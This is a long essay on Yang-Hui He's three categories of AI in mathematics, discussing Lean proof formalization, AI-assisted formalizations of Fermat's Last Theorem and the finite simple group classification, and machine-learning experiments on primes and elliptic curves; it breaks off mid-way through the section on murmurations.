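# Yang-Hui He's Three Categories of AI in Mathematics: Bottom-Up, Top-Down and Meta-Mathematics

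## What the three categories are and where they came from

Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, studied string theory for years before turning to machine learning in 2017, a change he describes in Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?*. His classification of AI in mathematics describes how mathematicians work and where in that work a machine can help.

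Bottom-up mathematics, in He's scheme, starts from axioms and definitions and derives everything else by logic. Software in this category proves theorems or checks proofs. Top-down mathematics is guided by intuition, experience and data, and it produces conjectures, which are precise statements that people believe but nobody has yet proved. Meta-mathematics treats mathematics as a language. Today that means applying large language models (neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) to what mathematicians have written. These definitions closely follow He's May 2024 preprint, *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery*. He has since reworded all three, and one of the new wordings changes what belongs in its category.

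He (2025), in *Mathematics*, uses prime numbers to illustrate both bottom-up and top-down work. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. His bottom-up example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose p₁, p₂, …, pₙ were all the primes. Multiply them together to get N, and consider N + 1. It is bigger than every prime on the list, so it cannot be prime, and some prime q on the list must divide it. But q also divides N, so q divides (N + 1) − N = 1. No prime divides 1, so the list cannot be complete. A reader can check each step without any intuition for primes, and so can a program, provided someone supplies the ordinary facts of arithmetic that the proof assumes.

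Euclid's proof doesn't show how densely the primes are spread among the other numbers. Gauss took up that question at sixteen, using tables to count the primes up to x, written π(x), and guessed that this count grows like x/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 168 primes below 1,000, where the formula gives about 145, and 78,498 below a million, where it gives about 72,382, so the ratio of the two gets closer to 1. Gauss had no proof. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found one in 1896 using complex analysis, which other people had to develop first. Gauss contributed a problem worth proving, which is the role He assigns to top-down mathematics, while bottom-up mathematics finds the proofs.

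He does not use the primes example for meta-mathematics, but it extends easily. Someone who wants to know what mathematicians have established about gaps between primes could ask a language model trained on the papers. The model would draw on the writing about primes and would not need to prove anything or look at a table of them. He's favourite case, which he described to Scientific American, concerns the monster group, a gigantic algebraic object. A colleague had a question about it so technical that experts could not answer it right away, and with a language model they traced the answer to a theorem deep inside an old treatise.

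### From two categories to three

The first version had only two categories, bottom-up and top-down. In *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures*, He (2021) reviewed experiments in which fairly simple learning algorithms predicted mathematical quantities from examples, and contrasted them with the older tradition of automated theorem proving. He classed theorem proving as bottom-up and the experiments as mostly top-down, which he described as insight from "a panorama of results and data" together with inspired experimentation.

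In 2021, He thought the biggest criticism of AI in mathematics was that machines lack inspiration. He answered by defining inspiration as experience plus trial and error plus "random firings of thoughts", and suggested that this definition makes it more amenable to a computer. His argument rests mostly on that definition, which a sceptic could reject. The history of mathematics supports him better, since practice often came before foundations. People used calculus in the seventeenth century but didn't have a rigorous account of it until the nineteenth.

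He also drew an analogy with two Google DeepMind programs that play the board game Go, describing AlphaGo as top-down and AlphaZero as bottom-up. AlphaGo learned from earlier matches, somewhat as Gauss learned from tables, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The analogy works for where each program starts, AlphaGo from accumulated experience and AlphaZero from the bare rules. It works less well for proof, since AlphaZero does not deduce its moves. In 2025 He himself pointed out that it solves Go heuristically and does not provide a guaranteed winning strategy.

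He was already using the terms loosely in 2021. He proposed asking two questions of any mathematical dataset. The first, whether it contains a pattern, was "in some sense" top-down. The second, which branch of mathematics it probably came from, was bottom-up, though guessing the branch has no obvious connection to axioms.

He borrowed the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" from theoretical physics, as he explains in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* (2024), the version of the May preprint published in *Nature Reviews Physics*. In physics, bottom-up model builders start at low energies, with the particles that experiments already detect, and work towards a deeper theory. Top-down model builders start at high energies, with a candidate for the deeper theory such as string theory, and work out what it implies for experiments. His categories keep the idea of working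 in opposite directions but reverse top and bottom. Physics puts the fundamental theory at the top, whereas He puts the foundations of mathematics at the bottom, and Gauss's tables, the nearest thing here to experimental results, belong to top-down work.

He added meta-mathematics as a third category in 2024, explaining that advances in language models made it "expedient" to do so. The view of mathematics that went with it was an old one. Meta-mathematics was not yet where his interest lay. In the slides for his talk *The AI Mathematician* (2024), the headings for bottom-up and meta-mathematics both carry the note "won't say much", and most of the talk is about experiments with data.

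Those slides introduce the three categories under the question "How does one DO mathematics?", as a description of how mathematicians work. Two years later, He's slides for *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery* (2026) repeat the same three lines word for word under a question about where AI for mathematical discovery stands, this time to describe AI.

In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a November article based on a September conference talk, He (2026) puts both descriptions of each category in a table, with one column for what mathematics is taken to be and another for what the machine does. In the bottom-up row, the machine builds propositions symbol by symbol from axioms. In the top-down row, it finds patterns, conjectures and new directions. The entry for meta-mathematics is language models applied to mathematics "with or without 'understanding'". In 2024 He wrote flatly that language models have no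 understanding of their material, and he gave the question of understanding as his reason for the prefix "meta-". In the 2026 article he leaves that question open. He also says there that the boundaries between the three categories have "all but dissolved" within a year, though he keeps them as "a serviceable map".

### The preprint and the published text

The most important change came in 2024, between the preprint and the journal version, and involves three early twentieth-century schools in the philosophy of mathematics. Formalism, David Hilbert's programme, treats mathematics as manipulating symbols by fixed rules. Logicism, which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead pursued in *Principia Mathematica*, holds that mathematics reduces to logic. Intuitionism, L. E. J. Brouwer's view, holds that mathematics consists of mental constructions, so nobody may assert a statement before carrying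 out the construction that makes it true.

In the preprint, He identifies bottom-up mathematics with Hilbert's formalism, ties meta-mathematics to the logicism of Russell and Whitehead "and ultimately Wittgenstein", and places top-down mathematics somewhat in the spirit of Brouwer. Meta-mathematics here means regarding any proposition as a set of symbols, and its proof as the sequences of symbols that lead to it.

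The preprint's definition of meta-mathematics is too broad, because it describes every formal proof. Suppose someone writes out Euclid's argument for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof in a formal language. The result is a sequence of symbols that ends in the proposition. It is bottom-up because it starts from axioms and definitions, but it also meets the definition of meta-mathematics. He more or less concedes the overlap when he calls logicism "closely related" to the bottom-up approach. The only remaining difference is the attitude of the meta-mathematician, who looks at the problem from a distance, as a linguist or computer scientist might.

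In the published text, He moves Russell and Whitehead to bottom-up, next to Hilbert, and models meta-mathematics on meta-science, which is research about research. Meta-mathematics now means looking at mathematics from a distance, especially through the mass of published papers, "without necessarily comprehending the actual details". This definition is much better because it separates meta-mathematics from bottom-up. Euclid's formal proof falls only under bottom-up because it deals with an argument, while a search through thousands of papers on primes falls only under meta-mathematics because it deals with the written record of arguments. The new definition also suits an experiment that He cites in both versions, in which he and two colleagues applied a simple language model to the titles of physics preprints, since sorting titles doesn't require following a derivation.

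But the revision is incomplete. The published text's later, longer discussion of meta-mathematics keeps the old sentence about propositions as sets of symbols, with Wittgenstein as its inspiration, so the article contains both definitions. He also still writes that his trio echoes the three schools "in some ways", although logicism now shares a category with formalism and meta-mathematics no longer corresponds to any school.

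Some smaller edits also make the paper more cautious. In May, He wrote that a linguistic database of all contemporary mathematics was "certainly many decades in the future". The published text omits this forecast. It also adds a remark about AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves olympiad geometry problems, which He uses as an example of what language models can do. He now notes that a non-trivial part of its success came from old-fashioned search using algebraic rules and a deductive database. That part looks bottom-up, so his example of meta-mathematics was already a hybrid in 2024.

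The philosophical terms are probably not very important to Yang-Hui He's classification. In the 2025 article He asks the reader's indulgence for using them loosely, and nothing in the classification depends on getting the schools right. His 2026 slides group Hilbert, Russell and Whitehead under "Formalism", which a historian of logic would not accept. Brouwer's intuitionism fits top-down mathematics even less well, because Brouwer did not use "intuition" to mean a hunch. Gauss's guess about the primes was a hunch supported by tables, and on Brouwer's view nobody was yet entitled to assert it. He recognizes the problem, since the published text adds that top-down mathematics "should be distinguished from" intuitionism. The same definition also refers to truth that "can only be attained in the human mind", which is odd in a classification of what machines can do, and He then argues that even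 a black-box system can help to formulate conjectures. The two statements are compatible if the machine suggests conjectures and a person judges them.

The name "meta-mathematics" needs more care, because logicians already had it. Hilbert's metamathematics is the mathematical study of formal proofs themselves, for example to show that a set of axioms can never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems are results in that field. The preprint's definition, with its strings of symbols, comes uncomfortably close to Hilbert's subject matter, and the published one moves clear of it: a language model that summarises papers about primes establishes nothing about the axioms of arithmetic. He does not discuss Hilbert's use of the word. He does set his own apart from that of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who used it in connection with mathematical logic. He makes a similar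 disclaimer about "top-down", which in philosophy, he says, means going from the less theoretical to the more theoretical. (Gauss, who went from tables to a general formula, would arguably qualify in that sense too.)

### What the classification sorts by

Yang-Hui He's categories sort by a view of what mathematics is, a stage of research and a type of machine, all at once. Better definitions do not remove this difficulty. The table below combines the views from the November 2026 article, the stages from the 2025 article and the machines from the 2026 slides.

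| Category | Mathematics as | Stage of research | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | a formal logical system | finding proofs | natural language processing |
| Top-down | a creative, intuitive art | finding interesting problems | image processing |
| Meta-mathematics | a language | none given | large language models |

The last row has a gap because searching the literature can help at any stage, from choosing a question to finding a lemma for the final step of a proof. The abstract of the 2025 article is uneven in the same way, because two of the three ways He lists for AI to assist mathematics are tasks (theorem-proving and conjecture formulation) and the third is a technique (language processing).

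The machine column has its own problem, because large language models are a kind of natural language processing. In the preprint, He had only two types of machine for his three categories: language processing for bottom-up and meta-mathematics, and image processing for top-down. The image can be literal. For example, a researcher can write a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other number, arrange a hundred consecutive digits as a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, and train a network to predict from the picture whether the next number is prime. But the researcher could also give the same digits to a language model as text. The stage of research does not determine which representation to use.

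The criteria agree closely for Euclid and Gauss, so the difference between them is easy to miss. They conflict when a language model writes a formal proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is bottom-up by stage but meta-mathematics by machine. If the same model instead guesses a new formula for the gaps between primes, the work is top-down by stage but still meta-mathematics by machine. Older software is also hard to classify. In the 1990s, a program called Graffiti was already generating conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines) from tables, which is top-down work, but He notes in his slides that it involved no AI.

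He has also tried sorting by research stage alone. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in June, divides research into four overlapping phases: setting the agenda, formalizing ideas, proposing conjectures, and solving and verifying results. It doesn't use the names bottom-up, top-down or meta-mathematics. It puts scanning databases and preprints for overlooked connections under setting the agenda. It puts AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that pairs a language model with automatic scoring of its candidate solutions, under solving, which avoids having to decide whether the system is bottom-up or meta-mathematics.

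The four phases make it easier to place a particular system, but He's older names tell us more about why anyone should believe what it produces. Bottom-up work, as He puts it, is rigorous by construction, and mathematicians can try to prove or refute a top-down conjecture. He had no such assurance for language models in 2025, and he asked what "vague sentences and potential word-salads" could do for discovery. In the case of the monster group, the model helped in a fairly mundane way, by leading to a theorem in an old treatise that a person could read.

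## Bottom-up: proofs built from axioms and checked by computer

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show how a proof assistant works. In Lean, the proof assistant that Yang-Hui He discusses most, the theorem takes the form "for every natural number n, there is a prime p at least as big as n." Here is the claim with a half-finished proof.

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
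    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  have h : n.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := sorry
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd⟩ := Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd h
  exact ⟨p, sorry, hp⟩
```

The first two lines are the theorem, where ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The rest is the proof, which uses n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) instead of Euclid's product of primes. The key step is the fourth line, which takes a prime p that divides n! + 1. Such a prime exists because every number except 1 has a prime factor, a fact proved in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proofs. The last line gives p as the required prime.

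The word `sorry` marks a gap. Lean accepts it in place of any proof but prints the warning "declaration uses `sorry`", which also appears beside theorem statements on Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization. The first gap is easy to fill, because n! is at least 1. For the second, if p were smaller than n, it would be one of the numbers multiplied to make n!, so it would divide both n! and n! + 1, which leads to the same contradiction as in Euclid's proof. Once someone writes both arguments in Lean, the warning goes away.

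Lean turns a proof into a formal expression, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of the logic. The check is the same whether a student or a language model wrote the proof. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms, and a leftover `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, appears as an additional axiom.

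He calls `sorry` a godsend for theoretical physics, where a researcher can write it in place of the missing definition of a quantum field theory and then compute with the theory. This is riskier than skipping a proof. A theorem that relies on a skipped proof is conditional until someone supplies the proof. Without a definition, there is nothing to prove things about, so the physicist has to assume every property the calculation uses.

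### From *Principia* to Mathlib

He traces this kind of work from *Principia Mathematica* to the Logic Theory Machine, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved some of the book's early theorems. He considers the program arguably the first AI system. Researchers later used the proof assistant Coq to check the four-colour theorem and, in 2012, the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups of odd order. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean, another proof assistant, in 2013.

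According to He, most mathematicians thought of all this as "somebody else's business" until 2019, when Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized perfectoid spaces, the objects for which Peter Scholze won a Fields Medal. De Moura thinks mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets strangers work together. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world "fill the holes".

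Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London, also ran the Xena Project, which recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates a year to type the standard curriculum into Lean. According to He, they finished in 2023 and all of undergraduate mathematics compiled, but this is probably an overstatement. In 2024 He described the project as still under way, and in the 2026 article he complains that as late as January Mathlib had no definition of the Bessel function, which plenty of undergraduates meet in a course on differential equations.

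### Gödel's objection

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a program can list the axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing then showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Yang-Hui He accepts that these results dealt Hilbert's programme a "fatal blow". He overstates them a little when he writes that there are undecidable statements "within any mathematical system", since every statement in the language of Alfred Tarski's axioms for elementary geometry can be proved or refuted from those axioms.

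He takes his reply from the mathematician Minhyong Kim, whom he quotes in the 2024 preprint as saying that the practising mathematician "rarely contemplates whether your daily proposition is provable or not". By 2026 the wording had become "hardly ever worries about Gödel". He adds that people can prove infinitely many interesting statements, and that mathematicians spend most of their days on those.

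Kim's conclusion is correct, but the argument for it is weak because it relies on a habit, which can be mistaken. Undecidable questions do come up naturally. The first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list, the continuum hypothesis, is about whether there is an infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, and mathematicians cannot settle it from the standard axioms. Mathematicians may also run into few such questions because they avoid problems that look hopeless. A program that made up its own statements would need some similar way to avoid them.

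A better reply is that Gödel's theorem limits which statements have proofs, and the results of Church and Turing limit the search for them. An undecidable conjecture would therefore always keep its `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. These results don't affect checking a written proof, which is a finite, mechanical job.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own axioms consistent (unless they are inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything). When a proof compiles, the theorem follows from those axioms. Mathematicians have good reason to trust them, but that reason has to come from outside Lean.

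### Fermat in eleven days

The practical obstacle to bottom-up mathematics was the labour of formalizing proofs. A proof written for people skips obvious steps, and someone has to fill them all in before a proof assistant such as Lean can check it. Autoformalization would remove most of that work by automatically translating ordinary mathematical text into code for the proof assistant.

Yang-Hui He predicted in the preprint that a complete database of mathematics was many decades away. He dropped that forecast from the published review but still thought it was "a way to come" before AI could choose proof strategies by itself, citing conversations with Buzzard and James Davenport. On 11 June 2026, Burtsev, He and their colleagues still called full automation of formalization "the long-term goal".

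Progress was already showing signs of speeding up. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes how an AI system called Gauss took five days to help a human team finish formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The 24-dimensional case took two weeks and more than 200,000 lines of code.

On 7 August, Anthropic set its Claude models to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it by contradiction in the 1990s. A solution would give a strange elliptic curve (a type of cubic curve) called the Frey curve. Wiles and Taylor showed that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that there is a modular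 form of a kind that does not exist.

He correctly reports that Claude finished in eleven days, but his figure of "some fourteen million lines" of Lean is slightly high. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives 13 million, and Buzzard, who compiled the code himself, measured 13.4 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Without automatically generated boilerplate, the count is about 10.5 million. The technical account, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, lists 29,511 theorems in the final proof, which contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms. Two independent checking programs confirmed the result.

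He also writes that Claude "auto-completed the entire Fermat project", meaning the one Buzzard has led since 2024. This exaggerates the scope of Claude's work, as He partly acknowledges by mentioning that it took a different route. Buzzard explains in *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, that he is formalizing a modern proof, while Claude followed a 1995 exposition. Claude also proved the deep theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. It built on earlier human work too, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from two projects, one of them Buzzard's.

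Still, people contributed little during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other mathematics, and occasionally told the agents what to prioritize. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early.

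Buzzard had planned on five years for the formalization, as he told an audience in Cambridge in *Formalizing Fermat* (2025). By September 2026 people were so used to such news that the formalization "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### The enormous theorem

In both 2024 versions of the review, He gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example of a proof whose details take more than a human lifetime to go through. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

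Van Doorn (2019) stated the theorem in Lean in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, using an axiom that let him leave out proofs, much like `sorry`. In a November 2024 discussion in the Lean community (2024) chat, one participant made a forecast that turned out to be much better than He's. They thought it hopeless to get people to formalize the proof but said AI might do a decent job soon, because the arguments need much less machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

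Axiom Math announced a complete formalization of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (late October 2026). Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Yang-Hui He cites the code as an example of autoformalization starting to work "in earnest". Cureton, Ilin and colleagues support the claim of completeness in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, where they describe a full version of the original proof with every logical step checked by Lean's kernel.

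Formalizing the proof took more than translation because the published version had mistakes. Most were trivial, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, so Axiom's team had to prove it another way.

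A week later, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines. Together, the three projects released between early September and early November contain about 72 million lines, more than 25 times as many as Mathlib. Machine-written code is wordy, so the line count overstates how much mathematics they cover. Axiom's formalization may be the best evidence against He's forecast of "many decades", because it was built as a library for other proofs to use. Nobody has the complete database yet, but the forecast looks far too pessimistic.

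In 2024 he also expected language models to produce new mathematics after they had the complete database to learn from, but they did so before it was complete.

### The six-sphere and the referee

He now thinks that trust in mathematics is "migrating from the referee to the Lean compiler", and he welcomes this because even the best journals have published papers that are wrong. The Unbalanced Group Theorem supports his view, as does a smaller case that Burtsev and colleagues describe, in which Terence Tao checked an argument from one of his own papers in Lean and found a subtle gap.

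He's main example is the six-sphere, the six-dimensional version of the surface of a ball. A complex structure on a space is a way to cover it with patches that look like pieces of ordinary complex space and fit together smoothly in the sense of complex analysis. The ordinary sphere has one, and the question of whether the six-sphere does too goes back to Heinz Hopf in the 1940s. In August 2026, an internal Claude model found that it does, in a paper of about 120 pages.

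People had reason to be wary at first. When robinhouston (2026) shared the paper on Mastodon, he noted that many earlier claimed solutions had failed, though he saw grounds for optimism. Bischoff and Howlett wrote in *AI solves 79-year-old math mystery of six-dimensional spheres* (Scientific American) that an AI had "apparently" answered the question. Yang-Hui He believes that mathematicians now accept the proof because Claude also formalized all of it in Lean, and the formalization compiles. He expects long proofs to be refereed this way from now on.

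But Lean checks only the statement it is given. If someone typed "or" instead of "and" in the theorem about primes, the theorem would be trivial, because p = n would always satisfy it, but Lean would still accept the proof. He allows for this by saying that a theorem is correct if the code compiles and "faithfully represents the problem", but he doesn't say how to make sure that it does.

The six-sphere is a good illustration. plby, in *HopfProblem*, a public formalization of the result, describes the complex structure as "compatible with its standard topology". Those words are essential. Without them the theorem would be trivial, since the six-sphere has exactly as many points as three-dimensional complex space, and one could match the points up in any jumbled way and copy the structure across. Someone who knows geometry has to notice whether the condition is there. (It is also enough: by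 a classical result of Michel Kervaire and John Milnor, the six-sphere has only one smooth structure, so the topology leaves no room for a cheat.)

This problem hardly arises for Fermat, because the statement fits on one line and a program confirmed that it matches the one in Mathlib. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it depends on definitions of all the infinite families and the 26 sporadic groups. If one of those definitions were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than people think. The main gain for a referee is that reading the definitions behind a statement is still far less work than reading 43 million lines of proof.

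The software can also go wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof relied on a function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. This produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the bug, which was not in the kernel, within five days. The problem was also visible in the proof's list of axioms, which included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiled code. So He's phrase "the Lean compiler" is a bit unfortunate, because the kernel is the part that deserves trust. Claude's Fermat proof uses no such axiom, and Buzzard, who also looked for signs of cheating, thinks a hack is extremely unlikely.

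Human reviewers remain a bottleneck. According to The Next Web, Mathlib already has about 3,000 proposed changes open, and its maintainers do not currently accept reviews by AI. None of Claude's Fermat code can be added to Mathlib in its current form.

### Verified and understood

Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, thinks a result isn't a theorem until people understand why it is true and can teach it to others, even if the statement is right and the software perfect. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), a late November interview about the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he would only call the result "verified".

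This seems too strict as a definition of "theorem". Mathematicians lectured on the classification of finite simple groups for decades while the published proof of one of its key steps was wrong, so a proof that people can explain may still be incorrect. Sarnak is more convincing about what mathematics is for. Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, and says that Claude's version "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing".

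He finished his article before the interview appeared and does not reply directly to Sarnak. In 2024 he was close to the same view, writing that scientists exist "to understand and to question". The closest the article comes to an answer is a scenario in which AI does everything from posing the problem to checking the proof, then keeps rewriting the paper until people can digest it. Anthropic also says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can follow. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard still has some of that exposition to do, because his grant also commits him to building a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will do it for him.

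## Top-down: finding conjectures in exact data, and the Birch test

A proof assistant needs a statement to check, and Yang-Hui He thinks most statements come from top-down mathematics. He argues that mathematicians usually go from data to a guess and only then to a proof. Readers don't see this in published papers because mathematicians write them backwards, starting with the definitions and leaving out the doodles. Gauss's guess about the primes came from tables, and according to He, Gauss computed tens of thousands more values by hand.

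He's other main example is about elliptic curves, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Some of these equations have finitely many solutions in fractions and others have infinitely many. The rank is 0 if there are finitely many, and otherwise a positive whole number that measures how large the set of solutions is. Nobody knows an algorithm that finds the rank of every curve. Counting solutions modulo a prime p is much easier, where the two sides only need to leave the same remainder when divided by p. For example, x = 7 and y = 2 is a solution modulo 11, because 7³ − 7 = 336 and 2² + 2 = 6 both leave remainder 6. In *Murmurations*, He, Lee and colleagues (2026) count 16 solutions modulo 11 for this curve.

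Around 1960, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer in Cambridge to compare these counts with the ranks. Curves of higher rank tended to have more solutions modulo primes. This led them to conjecture that the rank equals the number of times the curve's L-function vanishes at s = 1, in the sense that x² vanishes twice at 0. The L-function combines the counts for all the primes. The conjecture is still open, and in November Yang-Hui He no longer dared to predict how long it would remain so.

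He calls such material "Platonic data", a term he takes from the physicist Michael Douglas, citing Douglas and Lee (2025). These data have no measurement error. About a terabyte of them is free online, in databases of groups, knots, elliptic curves and so on.

Exact data can still mislead, because every table is finite. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to be more common than primes that leave remainder 1. In a running count, the remainder-1 primes first take the lead at 26,861. Someone with an exact table up to 20,000 might have conjectured that they never do.

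### Guessing the next term

Yang-Hui He's simplest experiment uses three sequences of 0s and 1s. The first marks the multiples of 3, the second marks the primes among the odd numbers, and the third records whether each whole number has an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). A program takes 100 consecutive terms and has to predict the next one. Sliding this window along the sequence gives 50,000 samples, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The programs are basic, such as a neural network with one layer of 20 units, and most do about equally well.

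He reports two scores for each sequence. What he calls precision is the share of answers that are right, which most people in machine learning call accuracy. The other score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correctly predicted 1s and 0s, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrongly predicted 1s and 0s. A perfect program scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

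Accuracy alone can be misleading. About 81% of the odd numbers below 100,000 are not prime, so a program that always answered "not prime" would score 0.81 without learning anything. To avoid this, Yang-Hui He balances the data, discarding non-primes until they are as common as primes.

The results were (1.0, 1.0) for multiples of 3, (0.8, 0.6) for primes and (0.5, 0.001) for the parity of the number of prime factors. In 2024, He suggested that the machine might be finding some version of the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of finding primes by crossing out multiples of 3, then 5, then 7, and so on.

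He does not compare the score for primes with that of a simple rule, so the figures in this paragraph are not his. Below 100,000 there are 9,591 odd primes and 40,409 other odd numbers, and 23,332 of the latter are multiples of 3 or 5. A program that rejects every multiple of 3 or 5 and calls every other odd number prime gets nearly all the primes right and 58% of the non-primes. On balanced data that gives about (0.79, 0.64), which is roughly what the machine achieved. A complete sieve up to 100,000 has to cross out the multiples of 64 odd primes, so if the machine found a sieve, it probably got little further than 3 and 5.

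A program can do this without knowing anything about division. Multiples of 3 occupy every third place in the list of odd numbers, and after 3 itself those places all contain a 0. If the terms 3, 6, 9 and so on places before the next number are all 0, that number is almost certainly a multiple of 3. The pattern repeats forever, so the method should work just as well for terms far beyond the window. In an earlier version of the experiment, He asked for a term 10,000 places beyond it and still got (0.77, 0.60). I expect such a program to misclassify 49, 77 and 91 as primes, which would be easy to check.

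The score for the parity of the number of prime factors is no better than tossing a coin, which is unsurprising. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the running total of this sequence (adding 1 for even and subtracting 1 for odd) grows hardly faster than it would for coin tosses. The sequence is completely determined, since anyone can compute it by factoring the numbers, but small programs can't predict it from a window of 100 terms.

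### Calabi–Yau spaces as pictures

He first tried this kind of learning in 2017 on Calabi–Yau manifolds, the six-dimensional shapes that string theorists use to describe the extra dimensions of space. Many of them are the solution sets of polynomial equations, and a matrix of small whole numbers records the degrees of the polynomials. In the late 1980s, physicists used a supercomputer at CERN to list 7,890 of these matrices.

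He had just trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and he turned the matrices into images too, with a purple pixel for each 0, green for 1 and red for 2. Each image's label was a Hodge number, which describes the manifold's shape, roughly by counting holes of a certain kind. Calculating one normally takes long algebra that He describes as a rite of passage for PhD students. The network was given none of that algebra but was soon right about 90% of the time, and later networks exceeded 99.9%.

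No theorem followed, because nobody could extract a formula from the network. Douglas and Lee see this as a general difficulty, since mathematicians need precise conjectures and proofs, which a black box doesn't provide.

In 2021, He was not sure that this mattered. He argued that a program that is right 100% of the time is as good as a formula, and that some exact formulas are useless anyway. His example was a supposed formula for the nth prime that requires computing n!, though it actually gives n + 1 when that is prime and 2 otherwise. By 2026 he had decided that "an oracle is not mathematics". The later view is more convincing, at least for top-down mathematics, because without a statement there is nothing to prove.

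He's slogan that top-down mathematics is image processing comes from this experiment. A researcher can write almost any mathematical object as a grid of numbers, label it with the answer, and train a network on the labelled examples. He compares this to how mathematicians develop intuition by doing many calculations.

The slogan works better for some data than for others. In a ten-by-ten grid of consecutive whole numbers, every number in a column has the same last digit, so the picture shows the primes above 5 occupying only four columns. But swapping two rows of a Calabi–Yau matrix changes the picture without changing the manifold, so which pixels are next to each other matters much less than it does in a photograph.

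### Murmurations

A network's success can still lead to a conjecture if someone asks why it succeeds. This happened after He began working with the number theorists Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver in 2020. Earlier attempts to learn about elliptic curves from the coefficients of their equations had done little better than the experiments on primes. The three tried a different description of each curve E, using the numbers

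a_p(E) = p − N_p(E),

where N_p(E) is the number of solutions modulo p. For the curve above, a₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5. With these numbers, simple programs could predict the rank with an accuracy of about 98%.

Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), Pozdnyakov took curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000 and averaged a_p separately for ranks 0 and 1. A curve's conductor is a whole number that measures its complexity, and the conductor's prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates. The averages, taken over 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1 according to Kumar's *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), formed two waves. The plot reminded Oliver of a murmuration, or flock of starlings.

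The quantity in the plot is just an average:

m(p) = (1/|S|) × Σ a_p(E), summed over the curves E in S.

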